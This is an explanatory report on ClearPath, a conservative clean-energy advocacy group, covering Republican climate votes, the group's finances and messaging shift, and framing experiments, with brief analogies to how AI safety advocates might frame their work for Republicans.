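# ClearPath, conservative clean-energy advocacy and the case for framing AI safety as innovation

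## Republicans and climate policy before ClearPath

ClearPath is a policy organization in Washington, D.C., that promotes low-carbon energy to Republicans. Jay Faison, a conservative businessman from North Carolina, founded it in 2014 with his own money. It works mainly on nuclear power, federal energy research and carbon capture, which means separating carbon dioxide from exhaust gas or air to store or use it. It does not campaign for limits on emissions. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Republicans learn to love clean energy?*, Faison summed up the conservative agenda as "less regulation and more innovation." This is an example of innovation framing, which presents a policy as a way to develop technology, grow the economy and compete, instead of as a limit on harm.

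Faison took this message to a party whose members in Congress had voted against almost every climate limit put before them.

### Limits, prices and money for technology

Greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, trap heat in the atmosphere. An emissions limit is a binding cap on how much of these gases anyone may release. For example, the Clean Power Plan, a set of rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Obama, set the first national limits on carbon from existing power plants, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *2015 Scorecard Vote*.

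A carbon price is a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide released. At $40 a ton, a power plant that releases a million tons a year would owe $40 million, and its owners could work out whether paying the charge or cutting emissions was cheaper.

The government subsidizes technology by paying for research, or by offering loans and tax breaks to companies that build cleaner equipment, without requiring anyone to cut emissions. AFP's *Senate Adopts Voluntary Measures To Curb Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2005) describes a typical case, federal loans for developers of emissions-reducing technology.

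Most of the climate bills that divided Republicans in the 2000s proposed cap-and-trade. Under this system, officials set a ceiling on total emissions, issue permits up to that ceiling and let companies trade them, so the market sets the price of emitting a ton. Voteview's *110th Congress > Senate > Vote 587* summarizes a 2008 Senate bill of this type. The EPA would have issued fewer permits each year from 2012 to 2050, and a new public corporation would have auctioned some of them. The bill would have covered any facility using more than 5,000 tons of coal a year, along with fuel importers and several other groups.

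### The votes, 1997 to 2015

Reluctance about climate policy was bipartisan at first. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on the conditions under which the United States should sign any treaty on greenhouse gases (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 205*).

Six years later John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, and Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed a Senate amendment to cap industrial emissions. *McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill Rejected by Senate* (Joy, 2003) explains that companies over their limit could have bought credits. President George W. Bush wanted any reductions to be voluntary, and the amendment failed, 43 to 55. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003) lists six Republicans in favor: McCain, Lincoln Chafee, Susan Collins, Judd Gregg, Richard Lugar and Olympia Snowe.

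In June 2005, McCain and Lieberman offered a new version that included more than $600 million for new nuclear plants, by the count of Senator Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat. The money was apparently meant to attract Republican votes, but the Republican total stayed at six. Four Democrats who had supported the cap in 2003, including Feingold, now opposed it, and the amendment failed 38 to 60. Salon's *While world burns, Democrats say no to nukes* (2005) attributed the loss to the nuclear money. In PBS's *Energy Bill Debate*, the environmental lobbyist John Stanton attributed the unchanged Republican total to heavy White House pressure on Republican senators not to cross over. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether nuclear subsidies can win Republican support when senators face less pressure.

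Some Republicans would support a statement in favor of emissions limits but not a law imposing them. Right after rejecting the cap, the Senate took up a nonbinding statement that Congress should enact "mandatory, market-based limits" on emissions. James Inhofe of Oklahoma tried to block it and lost, 44 to 53, according to AIP's *Shift in Senate Thinking on Climate Change* (2005). Democrats and the chamber's one independent held only 45 seats, so at least eight Republicans must have voted against him. Inhofe explained the result by saying that the statement gave senators cover.

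Republican support for climate policy peaked in 2008. Both presidential nominees, including McCain for the Republicans, supported a mandatory, economy-wide cap-and-trade system, according to C2ES's *The 2008 Candidates and Climate Change*. The Republican platform that year endorsed "technology-driven, market-based solutions" to decrease emissions, as reproduced in *Republican Party Stances on the Issue of Climate Change*. But in the Senate, a cap-and-trade bill from Lieberman and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, got only 48 of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, who represented coal-producing Kentucky, objected to the bill's cost and called it "a huge tax increase," according to PBS NewsHour's *Climate Change Bill Blocked, Left to New Congress* (2008).

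A year later, with Democrats in control of Congress and the White House, the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act by 219 to 212. The bill would have cut emissions 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050. The Senate brought no companion bill to the floor that year, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 8 Republicans in favor and 168 against, with 44 Democrats also voting no. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009) attributed the Democratic no votes largely to farming interests and to states that burn a lot of coal. The eight Republicans who voted yes came mainly from the coasts.

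With a cap stalled in Congress, the dispute shifted to the EPA, which had formally found that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding let the agency regulate them under the Clean Air Act. In 2010 all 41 Senate Republicans voted to overturn it, but the measure failed 47 to 53 (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 184*). Five of the six Republicans who had supported the 2003 cap, including McCain, were still in the Senate, and all five voted with their party. A senator could consistently support a cap written by Congress and oppose rules written by an agency, but the vote left no Republican senator defending EPA regulation, the only route still open.

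The party's platform followed in 2012, when Republicans deleted its section on addressing climate change, as ExchangeMonitor's *On the Campaign Trail* reported, and opposed "any and all cap and trade legislation." In 2016 they added the sentence "We oppose any carbon tax," which Scientific American quoted.

Both chambers of Congress voted in late 2015 to overturn the Clean Power Plan, but Obama vetoed the measure. Overton's *Senate Votes to Overturn Clean Power Plan* gives the Senate count, and ProPublica's *House Vote 650* gives the House count. One supporter of repeal told the House, "We are not debating climate change," and said the dispute was over the president's legal authority (Congressional Record, 2015).

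In the table below, a vote to overturn an EPA action counts as a vote against limits. The Republican totals against limits for 2005, 2008 and the Senate in 2015 come from subtracting Democratic votes from the full count.

| Vote | Result | Republicans for limits | Republicans against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate 2003, McCain–Lieberman cap | 43–55, failed | 6 | 45 | AIP |
| Senate 2005, McCain–Lieberman cap | 38–60, failed | 6 | 49 | Salon |
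| Senate 2008, Lieberman–Warner, motion to end debate | 48–36, failed (60 needed) | at least 6 | 32 | PBS NewsHour |
| House 2009, cap-and-trade bill | 219–212, passed | 8 | 168 | ProPublica |
| Senate 2010, overturning the EPA's finding | 47–53, failed | 0 | 41 | ProPublica |
| Senate 2015, overturning the Clean Power Plan | 52–46, passed | 3 | 49 | Overton |
| House 2015, overturning the Clean Power Plan | 242–180, passed | 2 | 238 | ProPublica |

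Even early on, few Republicans in Congress supported emissions limits. About 12 percent of the party's voting senators did in 2003. The party's national position changed more. In 2008 it nominated John McCain, who had sponsored cap-and-trade legislation, but its 2012 platform ruled the policy out.

Scholars disagree about why Republicans came to oppose climate policy. Jean-Daniel Collomb, who studies American conservatism, reviews the main explanations in *Clean Energy Conservatives and their Opponents* (2026). Some researchers see a continuation of the older conservative fight against federal regulation, which climate policy seemed to revive after the 1992 Rio summit. Others stress the fossil fuel industry's influence on the party. Some conservatives may also have doubted climate change because they disliked the proposed solutions, a tendency psychologists call solution aversion. Voting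 records don't settle the question. Coal-state Democrats also voted no, which suggests that local interests mattered, but those interests don't explain why nearly all Republicans, from every kind of district, were opposed.

### Why technology money was different

The day before the Senate rejected the 2005 cap, it voted 66 to 29 to pass Nebraska Republican Chuck Hagel's amendment to the same energy bill. Hagel proposed about $2 billion over five years for research on emissions-reducing technology and for tax incentives to use it, with no required emissions cuts. Republicans voted 47 to 7 in favor, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 144*, and five of the seven opponents came from New England. Only six Republicans voted for the cap the next day. That August, Bush signed an energy law with a similar voluntary technology program and, according to the Congressional Research Service, no emissions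 requirement.

During the debate, Larry Craig, an Idaho Republican, made the conservative case for Hagel's approach. He argued that companies were already getting cleaner and that the government could encourage them without a new bureaucracy that might get things wrong. Steve Miller, who ran a trade group funded mainly by coal-based electricity companies, told PBS that senators had grown nervous about what a cap would cost the economy. He said they also doubted that American cuts alone would do much about a global problem, whereas new technology could spread abroad. At a Senate hearing a month after the debate, Craig asked the scientists testifying whether they would support a wide expansion of nuclear power, and Lamar Alexander of Tennessee told them that the problem could not be solved without aggressive work on nuclear power and conservation.

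A subsidy is also easier for a lawmaker to support than a cap on emissions. A senator who thinks the danger of climate change is exaggerated can still vote for a reactor program because it brings jobs or cheaper power, but has little reason to vote for a cap. Environmentalists saw at once that emissions might not fall if nobody had to cut them.

Free-market conservatives had their own objection, that politicians are bad investors. Lending federal money to one company and not its rival means picking "winners and losers," which Craig said with some pride the government had not done. In the passage Grist quoted, the 2012 platform said taxpayers "should not serve as venture capitalists for risky endeavors." DW's *Dismantling US environment laws* reported that the 2016 platform favored energy that could sell "without subsidies." The usual example of a bad government investment is Solyndra, a solar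 manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee.

The argument was still going on more than a decade after Solyndra. Collomb compared the public statements of four conservative groups between January 2024 and the election that November. ClearPath and Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions claim to favor climate action, while Heritage Action and the American Energy Alliance do not. None supported emissions regulation or a carbon tax, and none opposed expanding fossil fuel production. They disagreed about federal money. The American Energy Alliance equated government support for chosen industries with cronyism, and Heritage Action blamed the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's 2022 law with large clean-energy tax credits, for the rising cost of living. Jeremy Harrell of ClearPath countered that fracking, the technique behind the American oil and gas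 boom, owed a good deal to government-funded research.

All four groups also invoked China but drew opposite conclusions. Their arguments used national-strength framing, which presents a policy as a way to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. ClearPath used it to argue for energy investment that would reduce dependence on China and Russia. The American Energy Alliance said that subsidies for electric cars helped China and that the country should produce more fossil fuel instead. Appeals to national strength therefore do not commit a group to a particular climate policy. Collomb worked from websites and posts on X, so his comparison covers what the groups said, not what they achieved. He concludes by asking whether ClearPath and its ally want to decarbonize the economy or just to enlarge the energy supply.

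### Legal forms and congressional staff

American advocacy groups choose a legal form according to what they want to do and how much they want to disclose. A 501(c)(3), named for a section of the tax code, is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts, and the group can publish research and do a limited amount of lobbying, but it cannot endorse candidates or take part in campaigns. ClearPath's foundation is a 501(c)(3). A 501(c)(4) advocacy group can lobby freely and do some election work, as long as politics takes up no more than half of its activity. It can keep its donors' names private, but donors get no charitable deduction.

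A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission and cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction that year, and later recommends grants to other charities. Public filings list the charity that holds the account as the giver, so outsiders often cannot trace a grant to the original donor.

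Much of the money in this field goes toward reaching congressional staff. Lawmakers vote on far more subjects than they can study, so aides in their own offices follow the issues, meet lobbyists and constituents, and recommend how to vote. Committee aides, who answer to the chair or to the senior member of the minority party, prepare hearings, draft bills and negotiate the wording. The McCain–Lieberman amendment of 2005 ran to 132 pages, and senators do not write texts that long themselves. An advocate who can explain such a text to an aide, or quickly supply better wording, can affect a law without persuading voters. Aides also move on to agencies, companies and more senior posts in Congress, and they take their contacts and habits of thought with them.

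Policy expertise can't always win Republican support for a climate plan. In 2005 Pete Domenici, the Republican who chaired the Senate energy committee, considered a milder mandatory plan from the committee's senior Democrat, Jeff Bingaman, and then dropped it. Bingaman told the Senate that Domenici had found too much complexity and too many unanswered questions, which are problems that good staff work can fix. But PBS reported that Domenici backed out after meeting Vice President Dick Cheney and other Republicans.

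People who work on AI risk face a choice much like Faison's. AI risk is the prospect of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through misuse, accident or loss of human control, and AI safety is the work of reducing it. Those who do this work want conservative colleagues, partly because Republican lawmakers are more likely to listen to aides and experts they regard as their own. They can describe the work as preventing a disaster, which suggests rules about what companies may build, or as American innovation and a lead over China. The analogy with energy is limited, since AI has no obvious counterpart to a ton of carbon dioxide. Still, the Senate votes of June 2005 suggest that support for innovation may not extend to rules. Forty-seven Republicans voted to fund cleaner technology, but only six voted a day later to require anyone to use it. A recruiter who wins people over with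 the promise of innovation still has to find out whether they would support requirements too.

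## 2013 to 2017: a donor's foundation becomes a Washington policy group

Jay Faison came from a wealthy family in Charlotte, North Carolina, according to the public radio station WUNC, and made his own fortune in home electronics. His first job after college was with a government contractor that sold off the assets of failed savings and loans, where he came to think the rules for those sales were absurd. After business school he tried, without much success, to build a Blockbuster video franchise in Portugal. He then started the company that became SnapAV, which supplied equipment to audio and video installers. Faison (2016) told this story on ClearPath's website for readers who found his interest in clean energy "a tad suspicious."

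### The sale and the gift

Faison says he began to want a change around 2012. He persuaded his colleagues to sell SnapAV to a large private equity firm, put most of his earnings into a foundation and became a full-time philanthropist. His daughter chose the name ClearPath.

HeraldNet's *Republican megadonor urges talk on climate change solutions* says he sold his majority stake in 2013. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, dates the sale to 2015 and says the proceeds paid for ClearPath. If they did, the 2015 date can't be right, because the foundation already held $165.9 million at the end of 2014.

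That figure comes from the foundation's tax filing, which Siviq's *Clearpath Foundation Inc* reproduces. The filing also shows why sources disagree about the founding year. Faison formed the foundation in 2013, but it ended that year with one dollar in assets. It received the money in 2014, and he announced his campaign to the press in June 2015.

The foundation received $165,599,943 in 2014, nearly all of it in partnership or trust interests rather than cash. Public copies of the filing omit donors' names, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Filling a Void on the Right* (2020) attributes the whole amount to Faison and says it put him twelfth on the magazine's list of the biggest donors. The $175 million in the headlines included another $10 million for a related political nonprofit, according to Gardner's Reuters article *Republican Pours Money Into U.S. Climate* (2015).

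The political money came more slowly. The nonprofit, a 501(c)(4), took in about $4.5 million from all its donors between 2016 and 2019, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Clearpath Action For Conservative Clean Energy Inc*. Faison gave more through ClearPath's super PAC, a total of $10.3 million over the years according to LittleSis, a database of political connections.

Faison gave personal and political reasons for choosing this cause. He had hunted and fished with his father in the South Carolina Lowcountry and wanted his children to inherit the same land. He also thought conservatives had surrendered energy and the environment to the left, although Theodore Roosevelt had created national parks and Ronald Reagan had helped repair the ozone hole. He called climate change a problem worth solving, but saw little sense in American solutions that other countries would not buy. He denied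 having any financial interest in the outcome. He said all this in September 2016, after ClearPath had changed its message, so it is better evidence of how he explained the project then than of his original aims.

### From climate change to clean energy

At first Faison tried to change Republican minds about climate change itself. In 2015 he told WUNC that it was "the biggest risk and the biggest opportunity of our time." Gardner described a foundation that would explain climate science and the business opportunities in solar power to centrist Republicans. AllSides' *Republican pledges $175 million to push party on climate* (2015), which carries Politico's report of the launch, describes the aim as shifting the party's skeptical view of climate change and green energy through online advertising and grants. That July, E&E News reported his argument that the change would also help Republicans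 with young, female and Hispanic voters.

The foundation's spending in 2015 matched those reports. Siviq lists $250,000 for "greenhouse gas education efforts" at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and smaller grants for climate modeling and research on rising seas. The foundation also paid about $1.6 million for website and technology consulting and $1.5 million for public relations and communications. A $25,000 general support grant to the Heartland Institute, well known for disputing mainstream climate science, is hard to fit into this pattern.

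ClearPath's message was partly about innovation from the start. In the WUNC interview, Faison talked about free markets and entrepreneurs, and he objected to state laws that kept Elon Musk's companies from selling cars or rooftop solar panels. But he presented markets and entrepreneurs as answers to a danger Republicans should acknowledge.

By March 2016 he had dropped that condition. "We don't need to agree on climate change to agree on conservative clean energy," he said at the National Press Club (CityLab, 2016). The change was probably gradual, since, according to InfluenceWatch, ClearPath had released a poll on Republican support for clean energy in September 2015. A spokesman later called ClearPath a "clean energy, not a climate, organization."

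Faison explained the change by saying that politics drives policy, and policy drives an industry as heavily regulated as energy, so a project that had begun as online public education had to work in Washington. E&E News reported that he had also spoken at the National Press Club of a "vacuum" on clean energy among Republicans. Joseph Majkut of the Niskanen Center similarly told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that conservatives had had no voices on the right to listen to about climate policy, though he had a conflict of interest because his employer had received ClearPath money.

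Neither explanation includes data on how well the climate message had worked. Faison may have dropped it because it failed, or because he expected members of Congress to find energy easier to discuss. The timing is therefore poor evidence that innovation framing persuades Republicans better than a direct appeal about climate change.

ClearPath's priorities changed along with its message. In 2015 Faison praised North Carolina's solar boom. In March 2016, Morning Consult's *Conservative Clean Energy Guru Will Help Vulnerable Republicans* reported that ClearPath would leave wind and solar to liberal environmentalists and work on carbon capture, nuclear license renewals and simpler rules for hydropower. By September Faison was complaining that the left treated wind and solar as ends in themselves. His priorities were now nuclear power, hydropower, innovation and cleaner fossil fuels.

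Faison also became friendlier to oil and gas, at least in public. In July 2016 he told E&E News that Donald Trump's energy plan was focused on drilling, "which we're in favor of," though he wished it had more on technology and nuclear power. He praised the draft Republican platform for including nuclear power, hydropower and "clean coal." The final platform opposed any carbon tax. Faison still called climate change a real problem, but his positions meant that a politician could satisfy ClearPath without accepting that the problem existed or that anyone had to emit less.

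### The 2016 campaign

At the Press Club, Faison announced a $1 million digital advertising campaign. It included a slogan that liberals had misled readers and that clean energy was conservative. He was also opening a Washington office with four to six employees, and he chose Zak Baig to run it. Baig had been a staff director for Senator David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, and knew how congressional offices worked. Faison had not needed that expertise for an online education project.

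For the elections, Faison had set up the super PAC, ClearPath Action, that February and pledged $5 million. He told Morning Consult that this was too little to matter in a presidential race but "a whole lot of money" in a congressional race in a smaller media market. The ads would be positive, and ClearPath would not attack other Republicans, including those who denied that the climate was changing.

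The super PAC endorsed five Republicans by July:

- Senator Rob Portman of Ohio
- Senator Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire
- Representative Elise Stefanik of New York
- Representative Tom Reed of New York
- Representative Carlos Curbelo of Florida

Portman and Ayotte were to get at least $2 million in digital advertising between them, according to a news report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Faison had already given $500,000 to a super PAC supporting Ayotte, in July 2015, according to *GOP Climate Activist Gives $500K To Senator's Campaign* (Cama, 2015).

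SEJ's report described all five as supporters of action on climate change, and Ayotte and Curbelo had also signed on to measures in Congress acknowledging climate change. In his public message, Faison didn't ask for agreement on climate change, but his first endorsements went to politicians who already agreed with him at least in part, so their positions aren't evidence that ClearPath converted anyone. Faison's stated purpose was instead to prove to the party "that clean energy wins races," as quoted in DeSmog's *Republican Climate Activist Funding Environmentally Conscious Conservatives*.

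Faison's method was partly a reaction to Tom Steyer, a California billionaire. Steyer had spent $73 million of his own money on the 2014 elections, more than any other donor, and his group had advertised heavily on the air in states such as Colorado and Iowa. E&E News reported that the group lost most of the races it targeted. Faison planned to reach only people who were likely to vote on clean energy, and he hoped to shift the vote in close races by half a percentage point to two points. He promised to test every message against a control group so that ClearPath could quickly adjust its ads based on what worked.

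ClearPath's research gave him some reason to target a narrow group of voters. He wrote in September that most voters ranked clean energy as a low priority, but that swing voters who cared about it were easier to persuade than other swing voters. He estimated that there were 29.8 million potential clean-energy voters.

The super PAC spent $4.37 million in the 2016 cycle, according to ProPublica's *Clearpath Action, Inc*. That was about 6 percent of what Steyer had spent two years earlier. Besides supporting the five candidates, the committee gave $75,000 that October to the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports House Republicans generally, according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from Clearpath Action Fund, Inc. to Congressional Leadership Fund*.

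Four of the five candidates won. Portman beat his Democratic opponent by about 20 points, far more than Faison claimed he could produce. Ayotte lost to Maggie Hassan by about 1,000 votes out of more than 700,000. That is well under the half point at the bottom of Faison's range, so either the ads fell short of that range or she would have lost by more without them. The election results don't show which, but a control group could, so Faison's tests are potentially much better evidence than his candidates' record.

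Steyer's losses are also weak evidence against television campaigns, because he was supporting Democrats in 2014, a bad year for them almost everywhere. Faison's lesson about cost was reasonable, but the two elections don't show that targeted advertising works better.

ClearPath has kept the super PAC, which began 2026 with $3.63 million and spent $1.37 million in the first three months, according to its report to the Federal Election Commission (2026).

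### From grants to salaries

Faison's foundation had a legal form that suited a grantmaker. It had registered as a supporting organization, a type of charity that supports other charities named in its governing documents. Its documents named the Foundation for the Carolinas, the National Christian Charitable Foundation and ecoAmerica, a nonprofit that works on climate communication. In 2015 those three received about 91 percent of its grant money.

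The foundation had 11 employees that year. About two-fifths of its salary spending went to its chief operating officer, Rich Powell, a former McKinsey consultant who later ran ClearPath. Over the next two years, total salary spending more than tripled while grants fell by almost half. In 2020, the Chronicle of Philanthropy described ClearPath as a policy and advocacy group with a staff of 15 that had started out mainly making grants.

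The change was only partly complete by 2017. The foundation still spent more on grants than on its own employees. It had reported no lobbying in 2014 or 2015, but for 2017 InfluenceWatch lists $30,000 in lobbying for federal energy programs.

ClearPath then split its charitable work between two organizations. A new public charity, ClearPath Inc, took over the policy work. ProPublica's *Clearpath Inc* shows that it filed its first return for 2018. The original foundation kept the endowment and now operates as the 2040 Foundation. It had no employees in 2024, according to Siviq's *2040 Foundation Inc*. Later figures therefore have to cover both charities. The table draws on their filings and on two sites that summarize them, Impala's *Clearpath Inc* and Grantable's *Clearpath Inc*. The 2024 salary figure for ClearPath Inc is calculated as 60 percent of total spending, using the share given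 by Impala.

| Year | Charity | Salaries and benefits | Grants | Total spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Original foundation | $0.2 million | None | $0.2 million | Siviq |
| 2015 | Original foundation | $0.8 million | $8.5 million | $17.3 million | Siviq |
| 2016 | Original foundation | $1.9 million | $4.7 million | $12.7 million | The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Siviq |
| 2017 | Original foundation | $2.7 million | $4.8 million | $12.2 million | The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Siviq |
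| 2024 | 2040 Foundation | None | $12.8 million | $14.7 million | Siviq |
| 2024 | ClearPath Inc | About $8.7 million | $0.6 million | $14.6 million | Impala, Grantable |
| 2025 | ClearPath Inc | At least $3.6 million (pay of nine listed staff) | $3.8 million | $19.8 million | Grantable |

ClearPath Inc's revenue grew from $1.1 million in 2018 to $26.6 million in 2025. Besides hiring and training staff, the policy group now funds other organizations. Its latest filing shows grants rising again, to about a fifth of its spending. The largest went to conservative groups, including $750,000 for the Joseph Rainey Center for Public Policy and $520,000 for the Conservative Coalition for Climate Solutions.

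### Grants through donor-advised funds

In its early years, it was hard to tell which groups Faison's foundation was funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy objected that the vast majority of the foundation's grants went to the Foundation for the Carolinas and Schwab Charitable, which hold donor-advised funds. Neither had to disclose which groups eventually received the money. In 2015 the Foundation for the Carolinas received $6.5 million, or 76 percent of the year's grants, and the filing gives the purpose only as "support clean energy initiatives."

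Powell replied that all the money went to organizations that supported ClearPath's mission. He did not name them, but said they included conservative think tanks working on nuclear regulation, groups studying how policy affects the energy sector, and others doing communications work. Outsiders could not check this, and the foundation's 2015 filing describes a somewhat broader purpose than Powell did, including helping faith-based charities increase their "social impact."

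The arrangement is legal and common among wealthy donors, but it makes ClearPath's influence harder to judge, because a think tank that endorses the same nuclear policy may be an independent ally or may be partly funded by Faison. ClearPath Inc's 2025 grants are easier to trace because the filing names the recipients.

The money coming into ClearPath Inc is harder to trace. Grantable found $32.2 million in grants to it between 2020 and 2024, including $18.4 million through a donor-advised fund at Goldman Sachs. Breakthrough Energy Foundation, part of Bill Gates's climate network, gave $2.7 million. The 2040 Foundation gave $5.2 million directly, and in 2024 it also put $9.2 million into a Goldman Sachs philanthropy fund. Some of that $9.2 million may have gone on to ClearPath Inc, but the filings do not connect the two payments. If it did, the group would be more dependent on its founder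 than the list of donors suggests.

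## What experiments show about framing climate policy for Republicans

ClearPath differed in three ways from the environmental groups that had asked Republicans for a cap on emissions. It talked about clean energy and innovation and said little about danger. It proposed research funding and simpler rules instead of a cap. Its messenger was a conservative businessman with Republican staff. If Republicans were more willing to listen to ClearPath than to an environmental group, any of these three differences could be the reason.

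Anyone who wants to copy ClearPath needs to know whether its message, its policy or its messenger mattered. A group working on AI risk would change its message by describing safety tests for new AI models as a matter of national security. It would change its policy by no longer asking Congress to require the tests, and its messenger by sending a retired general to make the case.

Researchers have tested all three kinds of change on climate policy, though often two in the same experiment. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign people to read or watch different material and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, a large enough difference in the answers can be attributed to the material.

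### Changing the policy

The best-known experiment is also the most encouraging for ClearPath. In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University tested whether solution aversion could explain Republican doubts about climate change. Participants read a scientific forecast that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some also read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others read about a free-market remedy based on green technology.

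Republicans' agreement with climate science depended on the proposed remedy, even though the choice of remedy has no bearing on how much the planet will warm. Among Republicans, 55 percent agreed with the science when the remedy was friendly to the free market, but only 22 percent did when it was regulation, according to a passage quoted by The NESS (2014), the website of a New England skeptics' group. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy.

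Campbell and Kay also found that Republicans expected more economic damage from climate policy than Democrats did, and that people who expected more damage were more skeptical of climate change. That correlation fits solution aversion, but it would also appear if skeptics saw less reason to pay for a remedy. Random assignment in the experiment removes this ambiguity.

Liberals do the same thing on other subjects. When Campbell and Kay presented looser gun laws as the remedy for violent break-ins, supporters of gun control tended to play down how common break-ins were. Campbell told Duke Today (2014) that people deny facts that threaten their ideologies, "left, right or center."

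The 33-point gap is very large for an experiment of this kind, but each of the two Republican percentages is probably based on only a few dozen people. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, including Democrats. The researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

Campbell and Kay measured whether Republicans accepted a climate forecast, something Faison had stopped asking of them by 2016. Their result suggests that an advocate who offers technology first may make Republicans less defensive about the science. But if solution aversion explains this result, acceptance should drop again once someone proposes an emissions cap. The experiment did not test presenting technology first and regulation later, the order an advocate of emissions limits would want to use.

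Later experiments suggest that proposing a conservative solution to an issue may make liberals consider the issue less important. In four experiments reported in *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) found that pairing an issue with one side's preferred solution made liberals and conservatives disagree more about how important the issue was. People considered it more important when they liked the solution and less important when they disliked it. One experiment linked the effect to zero-sum beliefs, the belief that one party can gain only if the other loses. If the same happens with energy, Faison's slogan that clean energy is conservative could attract some Republicans and put off some Democrats.

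In June 2005, the gap between Republican senators' votes for technology funding and their votes for an emissions cap was even wider than the gap in Campbell and Kay's experiment. The comparison is less controlled because the two measures differed in sponsors as well as content, but these were real votes by nearly the same senators.

### Changing the message

The advice to talk about innovation is older than ClearPath. McCright and colleagues (2016) quote an earlier recommendation: "Americans deeply resonate with notions of competitiveness, leadership, ingenuity, and innovation." Other communication researchers had advised tailoring messages to the values of each segment of the public.

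Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested this kind of advice in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). They ran two survey experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. Each participant read a justification for climate policy, either that it would reduce the risks of climate change or that it would benefit the economy, community life or health. The researchers then measured support for climate policy and people's willingness to act themselves, in private life and as citizens.

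None of the other justifications did significantly better than climate risk, including the economic one, which is the closest to innovation framing. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the estimated effects on policy support were negative, though not statistically significant. A 2012 experiment by Bain and colleagues had reported that such messages could move climate change deniers. Bernauer and McGrath borrowed some of its wording but did not get the same result.

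Bernauer and McGrath found no significant effect, but accepted that different wording, stronger images or another sample might have produced one. They thought it more likely that Americans had already heard so many competing claims about climate policy that one more short text could not change their views. They advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, because other messages would draw money and public attention away from it.

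They also found that a considerable share of the people who did not consider climate change a serious problem still supported government action on it, although they overwhelmingly refused to do more themselves. Faison had said that Republicans could agree on clean energy without agreeing on climate change, and these answers suggest that some people can, though their support did not depend on an economic message.

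McCright and colleagues tested four messages about climate change, which emphasized economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship or public health. The first two resemble ClearPath's innovation and national-strength framing. All four had little or no effect on what people believed about climate change. Some participants also read a message denying climate change, which lowered belief in it, especially among conservatives. Political opponents nearly always respond, so experiments that present only one side probably overstate a new message's effect.

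Patriotic and moral messages have done better. Christopher Wolsko and two co-authors (2016) started from moral foundations theory. OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* explains that liberals respond more to appeals about harm, care, fairness and justice. The theory holds that conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity, so Wolsko's team wrote environmental appeals that presented conservation as a patriotic duty, as respect for authority and as a defense of nature's purity. Conservatives' views "shifted substantially in the pro-environmental direction," according to a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *How to Appeal to a Conservative's Inner Conservationist*.

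Baldwin and Lammers reported in 2016 that conservatives respond better to environmental messages about the past than to messages about the future, but later researchers failed to reproduce some of their results. The findings on moral appeals have held up better, and several other teams have reported similar effects.

The largest recent test, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), tried 17 ideas from experts on 31,324 Americans and measured whether they would promote climate action publicly, politically or with money. In one exercise, participants wrote about patriotic reasons for protecting the environment, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The most consistently effective exercise stressed that collective action works and feels good. Appeals to values such as purity were also among the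 more effective, including with Republicans.

Patriotic appeals therefore have better experimental support than economic ones, but they differ from ClearPath's argument about China. Wolsko's message described protecting nature as a loyal American's duty to the country, while national-strength framing is a promise that the country will beat a rival. A person could respond to the first and ignore the second, or want to beat China by burning more gas. The patriotic appeals were also for protecting the environment, whereas ClearPath asks people to support particular energy technologies.

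### Changing the messenger

Matthew Goldberg of Yale and three colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. They randomly assigned zip codes to receive online video ads or not. The ads ran for a month in the summer of 2019, and people in the chosen zip codes received about seven on average. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half from each set of zip codes. According to The Journalist's Resource, 540 of them were Republicans.

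The videos had four speakers whom Republicans might trust:

- Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian and climate scientist
- Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general
- Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina
- Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran the Niskanen Center

Republicans in the zip codes with ads were more likely than those elsewhere to say global warming was real (40 percent versus 33 percent), to think humans were causing it (29 percent versus 19 percent), and to expect it to harm future generations (41 percent versus 25 percent). The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* also reports that the importance conservative viewers gave the issue rose 11 points.

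These effects are large for advertising, since experiments on campaign ads usually find that they move vote choice by a point or two. But if the 540 Republicans were split evenly between the two groups, a difference of up to about eight points could be due to chance. The 7-point difference on whether warming is real falls just inside that margin, while the other two differences in belief exceed it. Randomizing by zip code instead of by person widens the margin further.

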